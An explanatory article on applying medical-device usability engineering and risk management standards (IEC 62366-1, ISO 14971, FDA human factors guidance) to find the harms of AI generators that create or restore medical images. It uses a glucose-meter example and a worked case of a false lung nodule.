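# Using medical device usability testing to find the harms of synthetic medical image generators

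## Synthetic medical images and the harms they can cause

A synthetic medical image generator is an AI model that produces medical images, such as chest X-rays, MRI scans or photographs of the retina. Some of these images show people who never existed. The model makes others by sharpening a real patient's scan, removing noise from it or converting it into another type of scan. Either kind can contain a false finding, which wrongly indicates that disease is present or absent.

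Medical device makers look for hazards before a product reaches patients by listing the tasks a user performs, working out how each could go wrong, and watching trained users handle a prototype. Whether this process would help clinicians find the harms of image generators depends partly on how the generated images are used, because a wrong image causes harm differently in a software developer's training set than on a radiologist's screen.

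### What a generator starts from

The simplest generators start from random noise alone. Many are diffusion models, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how these work in their review of the field, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. Developers take real scans, add noise step by step until only noise remains, and train a neural network to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new image that resembles the training scans. An older design, the generative adversarial network, trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

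Developers mostly use noise-only generators to add to the image collections they use to train other software, because real scans are scarce and privacy law restricts who may share them. The user cannot choose what images these generators produce, and Zhou and colleagues think this limits the direct use of such images in clinics.

Other generators take a request, which can be a category such as a breast type, a written description, or an outline drawn where the disease should appear. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, built one called ChexGen from about 960,000 chest X-rays paired with descriptions. They used its images as extra training data, and for a first round of training when there were few real scans of a disease. They also assembled artificial patient groups with chosen demographics to look for bias in diagnostic software. A lecturer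 could request an image of a rare disease to show students.

The generators closest to patient care start from a patient's own image or from a scanner's raw measurements. The usual motive is to save radiation, time or money. A hospital can scan at a low dose and have a model remove the resulting noise, or take fewer measurements and have a model fill in the rest. A model can also convert one type of scan into another, such as an MRI scan into a CT scan for planning radiotherapy. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine, discusses making PET scans, which show metabolic activity, from CT or MRI scans. It adds that nobody has yet robustly proved the clinical benefit.

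All of these patient-based generators are limited because no processing can recover a detail that the scanner never measured. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, make this point in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025). The model fills in the missing detail using patterns from other people's scans. The result may be a good guess for a typical patient but a bad one for a patient with a rare abnormality, since even a large training set can lack that abnormality altogether.

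### What makes an image false

An image generated from noise does not depict a real patient, so a tumour in it is neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. The image can, however, contradict the anatomy in the training data. Granstedt and colleagues give the example of a retina with several optic discs, where every real eye in the training set had one. They also mention chest X-rays with medical devices in unexpected places. Checking for such errors requires knowledge of anatomy and of the training set, and it can be hard to tell a mistake from a rare but real variant.

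A request gives reviewers something more definite to check an image against. If a user asks for a healthy lung and the image contains a nodule, the image doesn't match the request, however realistic the nodule looks. Ji and colleagues had two radiologists, with 10 and 20 years of experience, rate how well ChexGen's images matched their descriptions in 150 cases, on a scale from −2 (complete mismatch) to 2 (perfect match). Their average ratings were 1.41 and 0.49. Both preferred ChexGen to an earlier generator, but they differed by almost a full point on the same images, which suggests that whether an image matches its request is a matter of judgement.

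A user's request specifies only part of a synthetic medical image. Granstedt and colleagues note that a generator can satisfy the request and still get unrelated features wrong, so an X-ray with the pneumonia that the user requested may also have an extra rib. The request also usually becomes the image's label. When Ji and colleagues added synthetic images to a training set, they paired each one with the text, mask or box used to generate it. If the model had failed to draw the disease, the training set would include a healthy lung labeled as diseased.

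The standard is much stricter for an image derived from a patient, because the image either shows a real body correctly or does not. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, also from the FDA, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish false structures that a model adds from true structures that it removes. They warn that both are hard to see without a reference image, meaning a trustworthy scan of the same patient for comparison. Xia and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for realistic additions, such as a false pattern in a converted brain scan that could suggest Alzheimer's disease, and class an erased lesion as a general error. That usage may suit researchers who are building a detector for spurious lesions, but it is a poor fit for a search for harms, since a patient whose tumour has vanished from the scan may go without treatment. Here, "false finding"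 therefore covers both additions and removals.

Sometimes the input does not determine the correct image. Granstedt and colleagues give the example of generating a CT scan from a PET scan. The two machines measure such different things that the training data cannot yield one correct CT for each PET, so users must expect false content. The same happens when a patient has a disease missing from the training data. The FDA scientists advise against using generators for conversions like PET to CT.

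### From a false nodule to a needle

A false finding can injure someone only through intermediate steps, which device makers describe using terms from the risk management standard ISO 14971. That standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard.

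The textbook hazards are things like electricity and sharp edges, and an image does not sit easily among them. Laboratory tests are a closer model. ISO's companion guidance, which India republished unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), has an annex on them. There a wrong blood result counts as a hazard if it could lead to a harmful treatment or prevent a needed one, and one example of a hazardous situation is the moment a clinician receives it. Carried over to images, the scheme gives a chain like this:

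1. A hospital scans a patient's chest at a low dose and runs the noisy CT images through a denoising model. The model adds a small round spot to a healthy lung. This false nodule is the hazard.
2. A radiologist opens the cleaned images. From now on the patient's care depends on a wrong picture, and that is the hazardous situation.
3. The radiologist reports a suspicious nodule. No full-dose scan exists to contradict it, because avoiding one was the reason for using the model.
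4. Another doctor orders a biopsy and a needle goes into healthy lung. The harm is the wound, plus any complication such as a collapsed lung.

The case is invented, but the setting is plausible. Zhou and colleagues describe a diffusion model that researchers used on ultra-low-dose lung scans to support early screening for nodules. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) make the general point that AI output in radiology feeds directly into decisions about biopsy and treatment, though their review, *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, is mostly about AI models that read images.

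Someone could stop the chain of events at several points. The radiologist might check last year's scan, or ask for a repeat before anyone uses a needle. Two questions from the laboratory annex also apply well to synthetic images: would the false result look believable next to the other evidence, and does the clinician have another test to confirm it? Experienced clinicians query a result that conflicts with the other evidence, but they are likely to accept a plausible one.

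ISO's guidance also shows how to calculate the probability of harm from a chain of events. This probability is P1, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, multiplied by P2, the chance that the situation then leads to harm. In the worked example, a wire inside a device loses its insulation and a user removes the cover. Four independent events must coincide, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so P1 is one in 100,000. P2, the chance that the exposed user is burned, is 0.01, so the overall chance of a burn is one in ten million. For the false nodule, P1 is the chance that a radiologist receives an image with an invented nodule, and P2 is the chance that the patient is injured as a result. A manufacturer who can estimate only one of these probabilities may cautiously set the other to 1. For a new image generator, both would often be hard to estimate.

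Images that depict no real person can also cause harm, but less directly. If a generator leaves nodules in X-rays labelled "healthy" and a developer trains diagnostic software on them, the software may miss nodules in real patients at a hospital where nobody knows about the generator. Similarly, a student who learns anatomy from an inaccurate image could later make mistakes with patients. The people who could have noticed the error may never meet the people it hurts, which makes it harder to know whom to observe in a usability test.

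There is little official guidance on these harms. In June 2026 ISO published *Medical devices* (2026), which explains how to apply its risk standard to medical devices that use machine learning, but it excludes devices that use generative AI. The final draft, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), has an annex of example hazards and a warning about devices that fail "silently", without any sign to the user. Both would be useful to the maker of an image generator, who has to apply them by analogy and otherwise rely on the general standard.

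### Why plausibility matters as much as error

Nodules that look real are more worrying than streaks and smears, and Granstedt and colleagues base their definition of hallucination on that difference. They place each device error on two axes, impact (how much it matters for the task) and plausibility (how easily the user would mistake it for the truth). An error above a plausibility threshold, τ, is a hallucination, whether it is impactful or benign. An error below the threshold is an ordinary one, obvious to the user and traceable to a known fault, like the lines that cross a CT scan when the scanner could not measure from every angle.

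The threshold depends on the observer and the task. The FDA scientists cite a 2013 survey in which doctors disagreed with about a third of the diagnoses that patients had made for themselves online, which had seemed plausible to the patients but looked wrong to the doctors. The "user" can also be a computer program, and a program that trains on retinal photographs will not reject one with two optic discs unless somebody wrote a check for it. A false spot in the lung is harmless when a doctor is using the scan to look at the spine, but not when a colleague later reads the lungs from the same file.

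The claim that a device with fewer errors can be more dangerous follows from these two axes. Hospitals' safeguards against bad images depend heavily on somebody noticing them. A radiologist who sees that a conventional smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off, because the filter behaves predictably and its faults are familiar. A realistic false nodule prompts no such reaction. In ISO's terms, a model with fewer errors lowers P1, but if its remaining errors are more convincing, it raises P2, so the product of the two can rise or fall.

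A device that makes fewer errors can do more harm if those errors are harder to spot. Suppose an older device produces 10 serious errors in 1,000 scans, and radiologists catch nine and miss one. A newer AI device produces only four in the same number of scans, but they look so natural that radiologists catch one and miss three. The newer device therefore does three times the damage.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Granstedt and colleagues do not show that real devices behave this way. Their diagram of the two axes is a mock-up that is not based on measurements. They suggest that studies could locate the threshold for a particular use, but do not carry out any themselves. Until someone does, calling an error a hallucination depends on guessing who will be fooled. The definition is still useful in a search for harms because it implies that counting errors is not enough, and that someone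 must also find out what the intended users notice.

Testers can look for these harms in two broad ways. In prompt-based exploration, a tester gives a generator many or unusual requests and inspects the images it returns. In one case from *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, produced an abdominal CT scan with forearm bones laid across it. In structured use by clinicians, the approach medical device makers take, a team first writes a table of the users' tasks, the use errors that could occur in each, and the harm that could follow. The team then watches clinicians carry out those tasks on generated images, with no real patient at risk.

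## How the medical device usability process finds hazards

Device makers call this structured approach usability engineering or, in the United States, human factors engineering. The international standard is IEC 62366-1, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The American counterpart is FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016, revised August 2026). Both concern the user interface, which is everything through which the user and the device interact, including the screen, buttons, alarms, packaging and manual.

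The FDA illustrates its guidance with a blood glucose meter. Like an image generator, the meter affects a patient's health mostly through what somebody decides after seeing its output. A person with diabetes pricks a finger, touches the blood to a test strip in the meter, and reads a number. If the number is high, the person may inject insulin to lower their blood sugar. If it is low, the person needs sugar, and insulin could be fatal.

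### The steps of IEC 62366-1

The process covers normal use, in which people operate a device according to its instructions or accepted practice but may make mistakes. This standard does not require manufacturers to assess abnormal use, such as sabotage or deliberately ignoring a warning, even if they come across it.

A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The user may never notice the error. ISO adds that a malfunction with an unexpected result is not a use error, so it is unclear how to classify a generator's false findings.

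With some drafting work left out, and with invented details for the meter, the steps run as follows:

1. The manufacturer writes a use specification, which describes the medical purpose, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and how the device works. The meter's users might be adults with diabetes, some with poor eyesight, who test themselves at home.
2. The team identifies features of the interface that affect safety, and the use errors that could follow from them. The meter's screen can show both new and stored results, so a user could mistake an old result for a new one.
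3. The team lists the known and foreseeable hazards and hazardous situations. One is that a person with low blood sugar believes it is high.
4. The team describes hazard-related use scenarios. Each is a particular sequence of tasks, by a particular user in a particular setting, that could end in a hazardous situation or harm. For example, a man wakes at night feeling shaky, switches on the meter, sees the previous evening's high result and reaches for his insulin.
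5. The manufacturer chooses which of these scenarios to include in the final test. It can take all of them, or a subset based on how severe the harm could be, or a subset based on severity and other circumstances particular to the device and the company.
6. The team designs the interface and tries out versions of it along the way. This is formative evaluation, and its purpose is to explore the design's strengths, its weaknesses and any use errors that nobody anticipated.
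7. The manufacturer tests the finished interface for evidence that people can use it safely. ISO and the IEC call this summative evaluation, and the FDA calls it human factors validation testing.

The manufacturer may repeat steps or change their order. If step 6 reveals something unexpected, the team should often return to step 2.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) makes explicit the links between this process and the risk analysis under ISO 14971. The manufacturer carries out steps 2 and 3 as part of that analysis, and step 5 uses its severity ratings. The usability process adds to the risk file by identifying use errors that an engineer thinking only about component failures would leave out, and by testing whether the safeguards work. A company can keep the usability records in the risk file.

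Both standards also rank safe design first among safeguards, protective measures in the device or its manufacture second, and warnings and training last. For the meter, the designer could remove stored results from the opening screen, add an alert when the user is looking at an old result, or put a caution in the manual. The FDA prefers design changes because people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand.

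A company that has followed IEC 62366-1 may presume that its device is acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence, such as data from monitoring after sale, shows otherwise. That presumption depends heavily on step 4, because the final test covers only scenarios that somebody has written down. Reyes, Larée and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices*, complain that neither the 2007 edition of the usability standard nor ISO 14971 gives a detailed method for identifying hazardous situations. A companion report to IEC 62366-1 now describes methods in more detail, and the FDA's guidance describes several.

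### Perceiving, interpreting and acting

The FDA starts from a simple model of how a person and a device interact. The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides what to do, and uses the controls. The device responds and gives feedback, and the cycle may repeat.

Use can go wrong when a user perceives information, interprets it or acts on it, and the FDA's hypothetical test results include examples of all three. One user misreads a display because it is hard to read. Another sees a warning that the device is overheating but assumes it is wrong after several false alarms. Some users know the battery is dead but cannot open the stiff door to replace it.

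To apply the model, an analyst first breaks the use of the device into tasks. The FDA's list for the glucose meter has seven:

1. Place the test strip in the meter.
2. Prick a finger with a lancing device.
3. Apply the blood to the tip of the strip.
4. Wait for the meter to return a result.
5. Read the displayed value.
6. Interpret the displayed value.
7. Decide what to do next.

The analyst then considers what the user has to perceive, work out and physically do in each task. To insert the strip, the user has to see which end is which, know which end goes in, and have steady enough fingers to put it there. The FDA points out that diabetes can damage both eyesight and nerves, so the people who need the meter may be unusually likely to struggle with it.

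For each task, the FDA suggests asking what use errors people might make, in what circumstances they might make them, what harm could result, how the design could prevent the errors or make them less common, and how it could make the harm less severe.

Tasks 5 to 7 are useful to list because a designer might forget them and think the job is finished once the meter shows an accurate number. At that point, the reading has not changed the patient's blood sugar. The decision about insulin still has to be made, and a misunderstanding can make it wrong even if the meter has worked perfectly.

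### Recording the analysis in a table

The use-related risk analysis (URRA) brings these answers together in a table. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, describes the columns that the agency recommends. Here is an invented example of one row for the meter, turned on its side to fit the page.

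| URRA column | Entry for the glucose meter |
|---|---|
| Task ID | 5 |
| User task | Read the displayed value |
| Possible use error | The user reads the stored result from the previous evening, 240 mg/dL, as the new result, which is 50 mg/dL |
| Hazardous situation | A person with low blood sugar believes it is high and is about to inject insulin |
| Potential harm | Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), with loss of consciousness or death |
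| Severity of harm | Highest level on the manufacturer's scale |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control measures | The meter shows stored results only after the user presses a separate button, and displays the date and the word "memory" beside them |
| Validation method | Simulated use: the tester stores a high result in the meter, supplies a test liquid that gives a low one, and asks the participant for the reading and the next step |

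A full table includes every user task, and a task may need several rows. For example, the user could also misread the value because the light is poor or because they expect different units. Fiala and Maiorana describe the URRA as a "living" document, which the team updates as it discovers new risks during design.

The column for critical tasks largely determines the later steps. The FDA defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user if done incorrectly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care, so a task can be critical even if the device never touches the patient. For example, reading a number is a critical task if misreading it could lead to the wrong treatment.

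In the last two columns of the table, the manufacturer has to name a safeguard for each dangerous error and the test that will show whether the safeguard works. A reviewer can then follow a single row from the task to the evidence. But an error that nobody thought of has no row, and a reviewer can't tell from the table that it is missing.

### Why severity counts for more than probability

The URRA has a column for severity but none for probability, even though ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the two and the example of the wire with lost insulation relied on multiplying probabilities.

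The FDA says it relies on severity because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and because many use errors are impossible to anticipate until somebody simulates the use of the device and watches. An engineer can test a large batch of wires to see how often the insulation fails, but it is much harder to estimate how often a drowsy person will misread a number, because that varies with the person, the lighting and how alarmed they feel.

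A guess could also lead a team to overlook a dangerous use error. Suppose the team ranks use errors by severity multiplied by probability, and someone optimistically puts the chance of misreading a stored result at one in a million. The error drops down the list and may be left out of the final test, in which case the team never collects the observations that could have corrected the guess. If the team ranks by severity alone, the error stays in because insulin given to someone with low blood sugar can kill. A doctor has the medical knowledge to judge that severity without predicting how users will behave. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to consider testing rare scenarios if errors in them could cause serious harm.

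Ranking hazards by severity does not show how much harm a device will cause overall. A moderate error that happens every day may hurt more people than a deadly one that happens once a decade. The FDA also cannot avoid probability entirely. In one of its examples, several people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they have read the warning about infection. One explanation they give is "that's just not how I do it". The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because further redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. That comparison seems to require some idea of how often infections occur. Severity seems to be a good way to choose what to investigate, but a weaker way to judge whether the finished device is worth using.

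### Looking for hazards at a desk

A team can start looking for hazards before it has a prototype. One of the cheapest ways is to study known problems with similar devices, and the FDA recommends searching customer complaints, recalls, journal articles and MAUDE, its database of incident reports. Training and sales staff also often know which features confuse customers.

Task analysis, which produced the seven steps for the meter, gives the team a structure for considering new errors. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team then works from the bottom up, taking one interaction, such as applying blood to the strip, and brainstorming how it could fail and what would follow. Too little blood might give a wrong reading, which might lead to a wrong dose. The FDA suggests a mixed team that could include a patient or clinician who has used such a device, a design engineer and a human factors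 specialist, since each will imagine different failures.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The team starts from a fault, for instance "a person with low blood sugar injects insulin", and asks what could have led to it. The branches might include a misread number, a contaminated strip, and a correct number that the person misunderstood. This can expose causes that span several tasks, which a team going through the tasks one at a time might miss, but only for faults the team has thought of.

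The remaining desk methods rely on specialist judgement. In a heuristic analysis, a human factors specialist checks the interface against accepted design principles. In an expert review, clinical or human factors experts look for problems using their own experience. The FDA expects that several experts will find more problems than one would. The results depend heavily on how well the experts can predict what real users will do, which is difficult for someone who knows the device well.

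All of these methods are quicker than recruiting participants, and they can cover situations too dangerous to stage. But they are all limited by what the team can imagine. The FDA notes that the effectiveness of failure mode analysis and fault trees, in particular, depends on how many of the hazards and use errors the team can deduce.

### Looking for hazards with users

The methods that involve users differ mainly in how close they come to real use. In a contextual inquiry, researchers visit workplaces or homes and watch people use a similar device already on the market. They can ask why someone took a shortcut, and they may see interruptions or workarounds that nobody would mention in a meeting. In individual or group interviews, researchers can learn about past problems and opinions of a new design, but they hear only what people remember and choose to say.

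In a cognitive walk-through, a researcher guides a participant through using the new device or a mock-up of it. The researcher asks questions and encourages the participant to think aloud by describing what they are looking at, what they expect and what puzzles them. This can reveal misunderstandings that lead to no visible mistake, such as when someone presses the right button because of a mistaken belief and might make an error next time.

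In simulated use, participants carry out realistic tasks more independently, without putting a patient at risk. They might operate a device on a manikin or with its power off. Researchers record errors, hesitation and apparent confusion, then interview the participants. The researchers can focus on rare tasks or difficult conditions, such as dim light, that might take months to occur in a real clinic.

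The FDA regards simulated use as necessary even after a thorough desk analysis, because "use error is often 'surprising' to analysts". Desk methods involve no actual users and no realistic use. The FDA cites no data for this claim in that passage, but it is easy to believe, since designers know what each part of their device is for and have trouble imagining a user who doesn't.

For example, Reyes and colleagues asked 13 volunteers without professional training to use a hospital monitor that measures vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, as patients increasingly do at home. After a training period, each volunteer worked through tasks from a set of 26 scenarios while thinking aloud. One task was to set a suitable alarm volume, but the volunteers could not hear the volume they were choosing. One decided to "put a high number" to be sure of hearing the alarm. Others had the manual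 but did not read its instructions.

After the first group of volunteers, the researchers added interview questions about mathematical knowledge, familiarity with technical symbols and reactions to adverse events, because they had realised that these might affect safety. A fixed checklist would have left them out. The study is better evidence that users reveal hazards than that experts could not have found them, since a good designer might have predicted the alarm problem.

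### Exploring a design and testing the finished one

Manufacturers can run simulated-use tests for both formative evaluation and validation. The FDA lets them choose almost any method for formative evaluation but sets much stricter conditions for validation.

| | Formative evaluation | Validation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During development, often several rounds | At the end of development |
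| Device | A mock-up, a prototype or one part of the interface | An interface that represents the final design, with final labels and instructions |
| Tasks | Whatever the team needs to understand | All critical tasks |
| Participants | Any suitable number; employees may take part | At least 15 from each distinct user group; almost never employees |
| Thinking aloud | Useful | Not acceptable |
| Researcher's role | May ask questions and stop to discuss a problem | Lets participants work without interference |

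Validation testing bans thinking aloud because its purpose is to see how people would really behave. People do not normally narrate their use of a glucose meter, and narrating may slow them down and help them avoid mistakes they would otherwise make. This matters less in formative work, where the team mainly wants to know what the user is thinking.

The minimum of 15 applies to each group of users whose characteristics or tasks differ enough to affect how they interact with the device. If both nurses and patients use a meter, the manufacturer needs at least 30 people. The FDA presents 15 as a practical minimum, not a statistically correct sample size, and tests of some types of device may need more people.

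Several other rules help prevent unrealistically good results. Participants should receive the same training as real users, which may be none. Some time should pass between training and testing so that they have a chance to forget. An hour's lunch break is enough in some cases, and a day or more is appropriate in others. Participants may consult the manual if real users would have it, but the researcher should not tell them to.

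Besides counting failures, the researchers record close calls, in which a participant makes an error but recovers in time. They also ask questions to test knowledge that behaviour would not reveal, such as whether a nurse knows not to use a device in an oxygen-rich room. They then interview the participants, but this cannot replace observation, because a participant may make several errors without noticing any of them and so have no complaints.

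The FDA treats validation as mainly qualitative and sets no pass mark, so the researchers look for the cause of each serious error and ask whether a better interface would prevent it. In one hypothetical test, three participants begin flushing the tube of an infusion pump before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same confusion, which the company would have missed if it had only counted errors. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

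A company may attribute a participant's error to the test itself. The FDA gives the example of a participant who fails to check an expiry date because he does not expect to be handed expired parts in a study, and it accepts this as a "test artifact". The explanation is reasonable, but people may also skip the check outside a study because they trust their supplies. The FDA warns that many such explanations could mean that the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

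Most of the search for unknown hazards should happen in formative evaluation, while the design is still easy to change. A validation test can also reveal new errors, and the FDA wants its protocol to allow for them. But if a company skips formative work and then discovers design flaws in validation, the FDA treats that test as formative. The company then has to fix the serious flaws and test the changes. Promising better instructions or more training is not enough without evidence that they work.

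### The American rules in 2026

On May 29, 2026, the FDA issued *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, which covers how much of its usability work a company should send to the agency when it seeks permission to sell a device. The recommendations took effect on August 1. They do not replace the guidance on how to do the work, and neither document is legally binding.

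Fiala and Maiorana explain the three categories of submission:

- Category 1 is for changes that do not affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. The company sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 is for devices with no critical tasks, modifications that neither add nor affect any, and cases where the company can justify not sending validation data. The company explains its reasoning.
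- Category 3 is for devices where the FDA needs to see validation results. The company sends a full report, including the URRA.

A device with critical tasks does not automatically fall in Category 3, because a company can also consider how complex the interface is, how similar devices have performed and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. A simple new lancet for pricking fingers falls in Category 2 even though it involves critical tasks. An infusion pump whose monochrome controller is replaced with a touchscreen tablet falls in Category 3 because the interface is complex and such pumps have a history of use errors.

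In one of the FDA's examples, a company changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface as it was. This is Category 1, so the company submits no new usability test data. The maker of an image generator could perhaps argue the same after retraining its model, even if the new model's false findings were harder for radiologists to spot. The FDA also assesses other evidence about a device, so it might still examine the new model, but a usability review can easily miss a change in what the device displays if the screen layout stays the same.

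On August 3 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the agency lists three changes: it updated definitions, shortened the section on documentation, and removed an appendix with a model report, whose role the May guidance now fills. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations are unchanged, including the focus on critical tasks and validation with each distinct user group. The 2016 methods therefore still apply.

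The new wording is mostly closer to the international standards. The definition of formative evaluation now follows IEC 62366-1 and includes "unanticipated use errors", while the 2016 version referred to potential use errors that could cause harm. The FDA now defines a task as one or more interactions with a device to achieve a desired result. It has also added definitions of harm, serious harm and the URRA, among others, and replaced "risk management measures" with "risk control measures".

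The FDA's definition of use error has probably stayed the same, and it is narrower than the one in the international standard, IEC 62366-1, which includes harmless errors. In 2016 the FDA counted a user's action or inaction as a use error only if it differed from what the manufacturer expected, the result differed from what the user expected, device failure was not the only cause, and harm resulted or was possible. The 2022 draft of the FDA's submission guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, repeated those conditions, and Research Collective does not mention a change to them. A person who misreads a glucose result by one unit and does nothing differently has made a use error under IEC 62366-1, but probably not under the FDA's definition.

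Guidance specific to AI is still to come. A joint ISO and IEC working group has a project to write a third part of IEC 62366, on usability engineering for devices that use AI and machine learning. The project's start date is August 3, 2026.

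## Applying the process to an image generator: definitions and a worked example

The usability process concerns what people do with a device, but an image generator can produce a false finding even when its user operates it correctly. It is therefore unclear whether false findings belong in the process. The definitions support different answers, and the answer depends largely on what happens when someone looks at the image.

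### Whether a false finding is a use error

Suppose a lecturer asks a generator for a healthy chest X-ray and the model draws one with a nodule. The lecturer used the generator correctly, and an engineer could reasonably class the nodule as a device failure, like a broken wire or a flat battery. The FDA's 2016 definition of use error excludes results caused solely by device failure, so nobody has made a use error yet. The FDA's *Human Factors*, a web page about reporting incidents, has a stricter definition that omits "solely" and says a use error is "not due to malfunction of the device". The August 2026 revision probably kept the 2016 wording. If the FDA instead moved the definition closer to IEC 62366-1, as it did with formative evaluation, a malfunction would still not count as a use error.

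Now suppose the lecturer glances at the image, misses the nodule and saves the image as healthy. Although the false finding is not itself a use error, accepting it can be, and this case fits the 2016 conditions quite well. The manufacturer expected users to check each image, and the lecturer did not check properly. The lecturer expected to save a healthy chest and saved a diseased one. Device failure was not the only cause, because the lecturer would have rejected the image after a closer look. A student who learns from the image could later overlook a nodule in a patient.

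This conclusion assumes that the manufacturer expected users to check the images. If the manual describes the images as ready to use, accepting one without looking at it is what the manufacturer expected, so it is not a use error. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its number of use errors simply by promising more.

It also assumes that a check could have worked. Granstedt and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to identify every false feature in a medical image without a reference image, and an image of an invented chest has none. If no radiologist could have spotted the nodule, the lecturer's failure to spot it made no difference, and the device was the sole cause. The classification therefore depends on how visible the error is to users. A team can find that out only by having users look at the images, so it has no basis for dismissing false findings as device failures at the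 start.

"Failure" may not be the right word either. Granstedt and colleagues consider hallucinations in reconstructed scans an inherent flaw of methods that learn from data. A model that turns noise into a chest image with an unwanted nodule works the same way as when it produces a correct image, and no part of it has broken. A user who asked for healthy lungs would still call that a failure, so this argument probably won't settle whether the word is right.

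The problem fits more naturally into the FDA's guidance, which distinguishes hazards caused by use from hazards caused by device failure but recognises that some involve both. An accepted false finding is one of these, since the generator supplies the error and the user fails to catch it. The guidance also lists situations that give rise to use-related hazards, including when a device demands perceptual or cognitive abilities that its users lack, and when it behaves in ways that conflict with their expectations or intuition. A generator whose safety depends on radiologists catching nearly perfect false nodules could do both.

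The 2016 guidance supports treating the image as part of the user interface, though a manufacturer might object that it is only the device's output. The guidance's definition of the user interface includes "all sources of information transmitted by the device", and its task list for the glucose meter separates reading the displayed value from interpreting it. A user can misread a shadow on an X-ray just as they can misread a number on a meter. Research Collective reports that the 2026 definition still gives displays and device logic as examples.

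The manufacturer also can't easily get around this by printing "check every image" in the manual and treating anyone who skips the check as an abnormal user. Under ISO's current definition, abnormal use has to be both deliberate and beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. A lecturer who looks too quickly has not deliberately ignored anything, and the software could do more to make people look, for example by prompting for a short description before it saves the image.

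### Clinical decisions and the usability standard

Another obstacle was the scope of the 2007 edition of the usability standard, which ISO and the IEC said did not apply to clinical decision-making about the use of a device. For a model that removes noise from patients' scans, this would exclude much of the harm, which usually reaches patients through a clinician's decision to operate, treat or wait.

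That edition has been obsolete since 2015, and the scope clause of the current one has no such exclusion. This change does not require anyone to test clinical judgement, and the standard still covers only the user interface. But ISO's 2020 amendment changed a note in the scope clause. The 2015 note distinguished "direct physical hazards" from a loss of clinical functionality, while the new note includes "loss or degradation of clinical performance" among the hazards that use error can lead to. A misread image fits that description much better than it fits physical hazards such as sharp edges and electric shocks.

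A usability team can test whether a radiologist notices a spot on a processed scan, believes it, and realises that the software might have invented it. Whether a real spot of that size deserves a biopsy is a medical question, and changing the screen design can't settle it. The FDA's task list for the glucose meter goes a little further, since it ends with the user deciding what to do, but the purpose is still to find out whether the device has led the user into a bad decision.

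### The example of the changed lesion detector

The FDA's example of the changed lesion-detection algorithm is the best evidence that a regulator might leave a model's errors out of a usability review. The example falls in Category 1, the lightest category of submission. Fiala and Maiorana's sample text for the company's submission is only two short paragraphs, the second of which states that "no additional risk-control measures are necessary".

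Changing the algorithm could make the doctor's task harder even if the screen stays the same. Suppose the software marks suspicious areas on a video and the doctor decides whether to believe each mark. The old algorithm's false marks fell on bubbles, which were easy to dismiss. The new one finds more real lesions, but its false marks fall on folds of tissue that look very much like lesions.

The order of questions in the FDA's flowchart makes this easy to miss. The question about interface changes comes before the one about critical tasks, so a company that reports an unchanged interface goes straight to Category 1 without having to consider whether the new algorithm affects a critical task.

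But the category determines only what a company sends to the FDA. At the event where Fiala and Maiorana presented the guidance, Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3. The company has to decide under its own procedures when to test, and the FDA recommends that it keep its human factors records whether or not it submits them. The lesion example therefore shows that the usability part of the submission might not mention false marks, not that the FDA considers them irrelevant to use.

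A generator would also not always qualify for Category 1. A maker with no similar product of its own to refer to starts at the question about critical tasks. Even an update might not qualify. In another example, a company enlarges the reservoir of an implanted drug pump and has to describe the new volume in the labelling, and this labelling change alone moves the submission to Category 2. If the maker of a retrained generator published new error rates in its manual, it would arguably have changed its labelling too.

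The process is weakest when a generator changes often and its manual is too vague to need updating. For modified devices, the FDA recommends a comparative URRA, which sets out how the risks have changed. This would help only if the team looked at new images with users. A team that checked only the menus and buttons would find the same tasks in every row and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

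### When a generator is legally a medical device

Broadly, a product is a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. European law has a similar test based on intended purpose. A model that a company sells to hospitals to clean up low-dose CT scans is a device because radiologists will use the results to diagnose patients.

A text-to-image generator that a company sells for making lecture slides is probably not a device, however realistic its images are. A generator that supplies training data for diagnostic software is a less obvious case, because the software is a device but the generator looks more like a tool for making it. The same lecture-slide generator could become a device if the company began advertising it as a way to predict how a patient's lungs will look next year, since that is a medical purpose.

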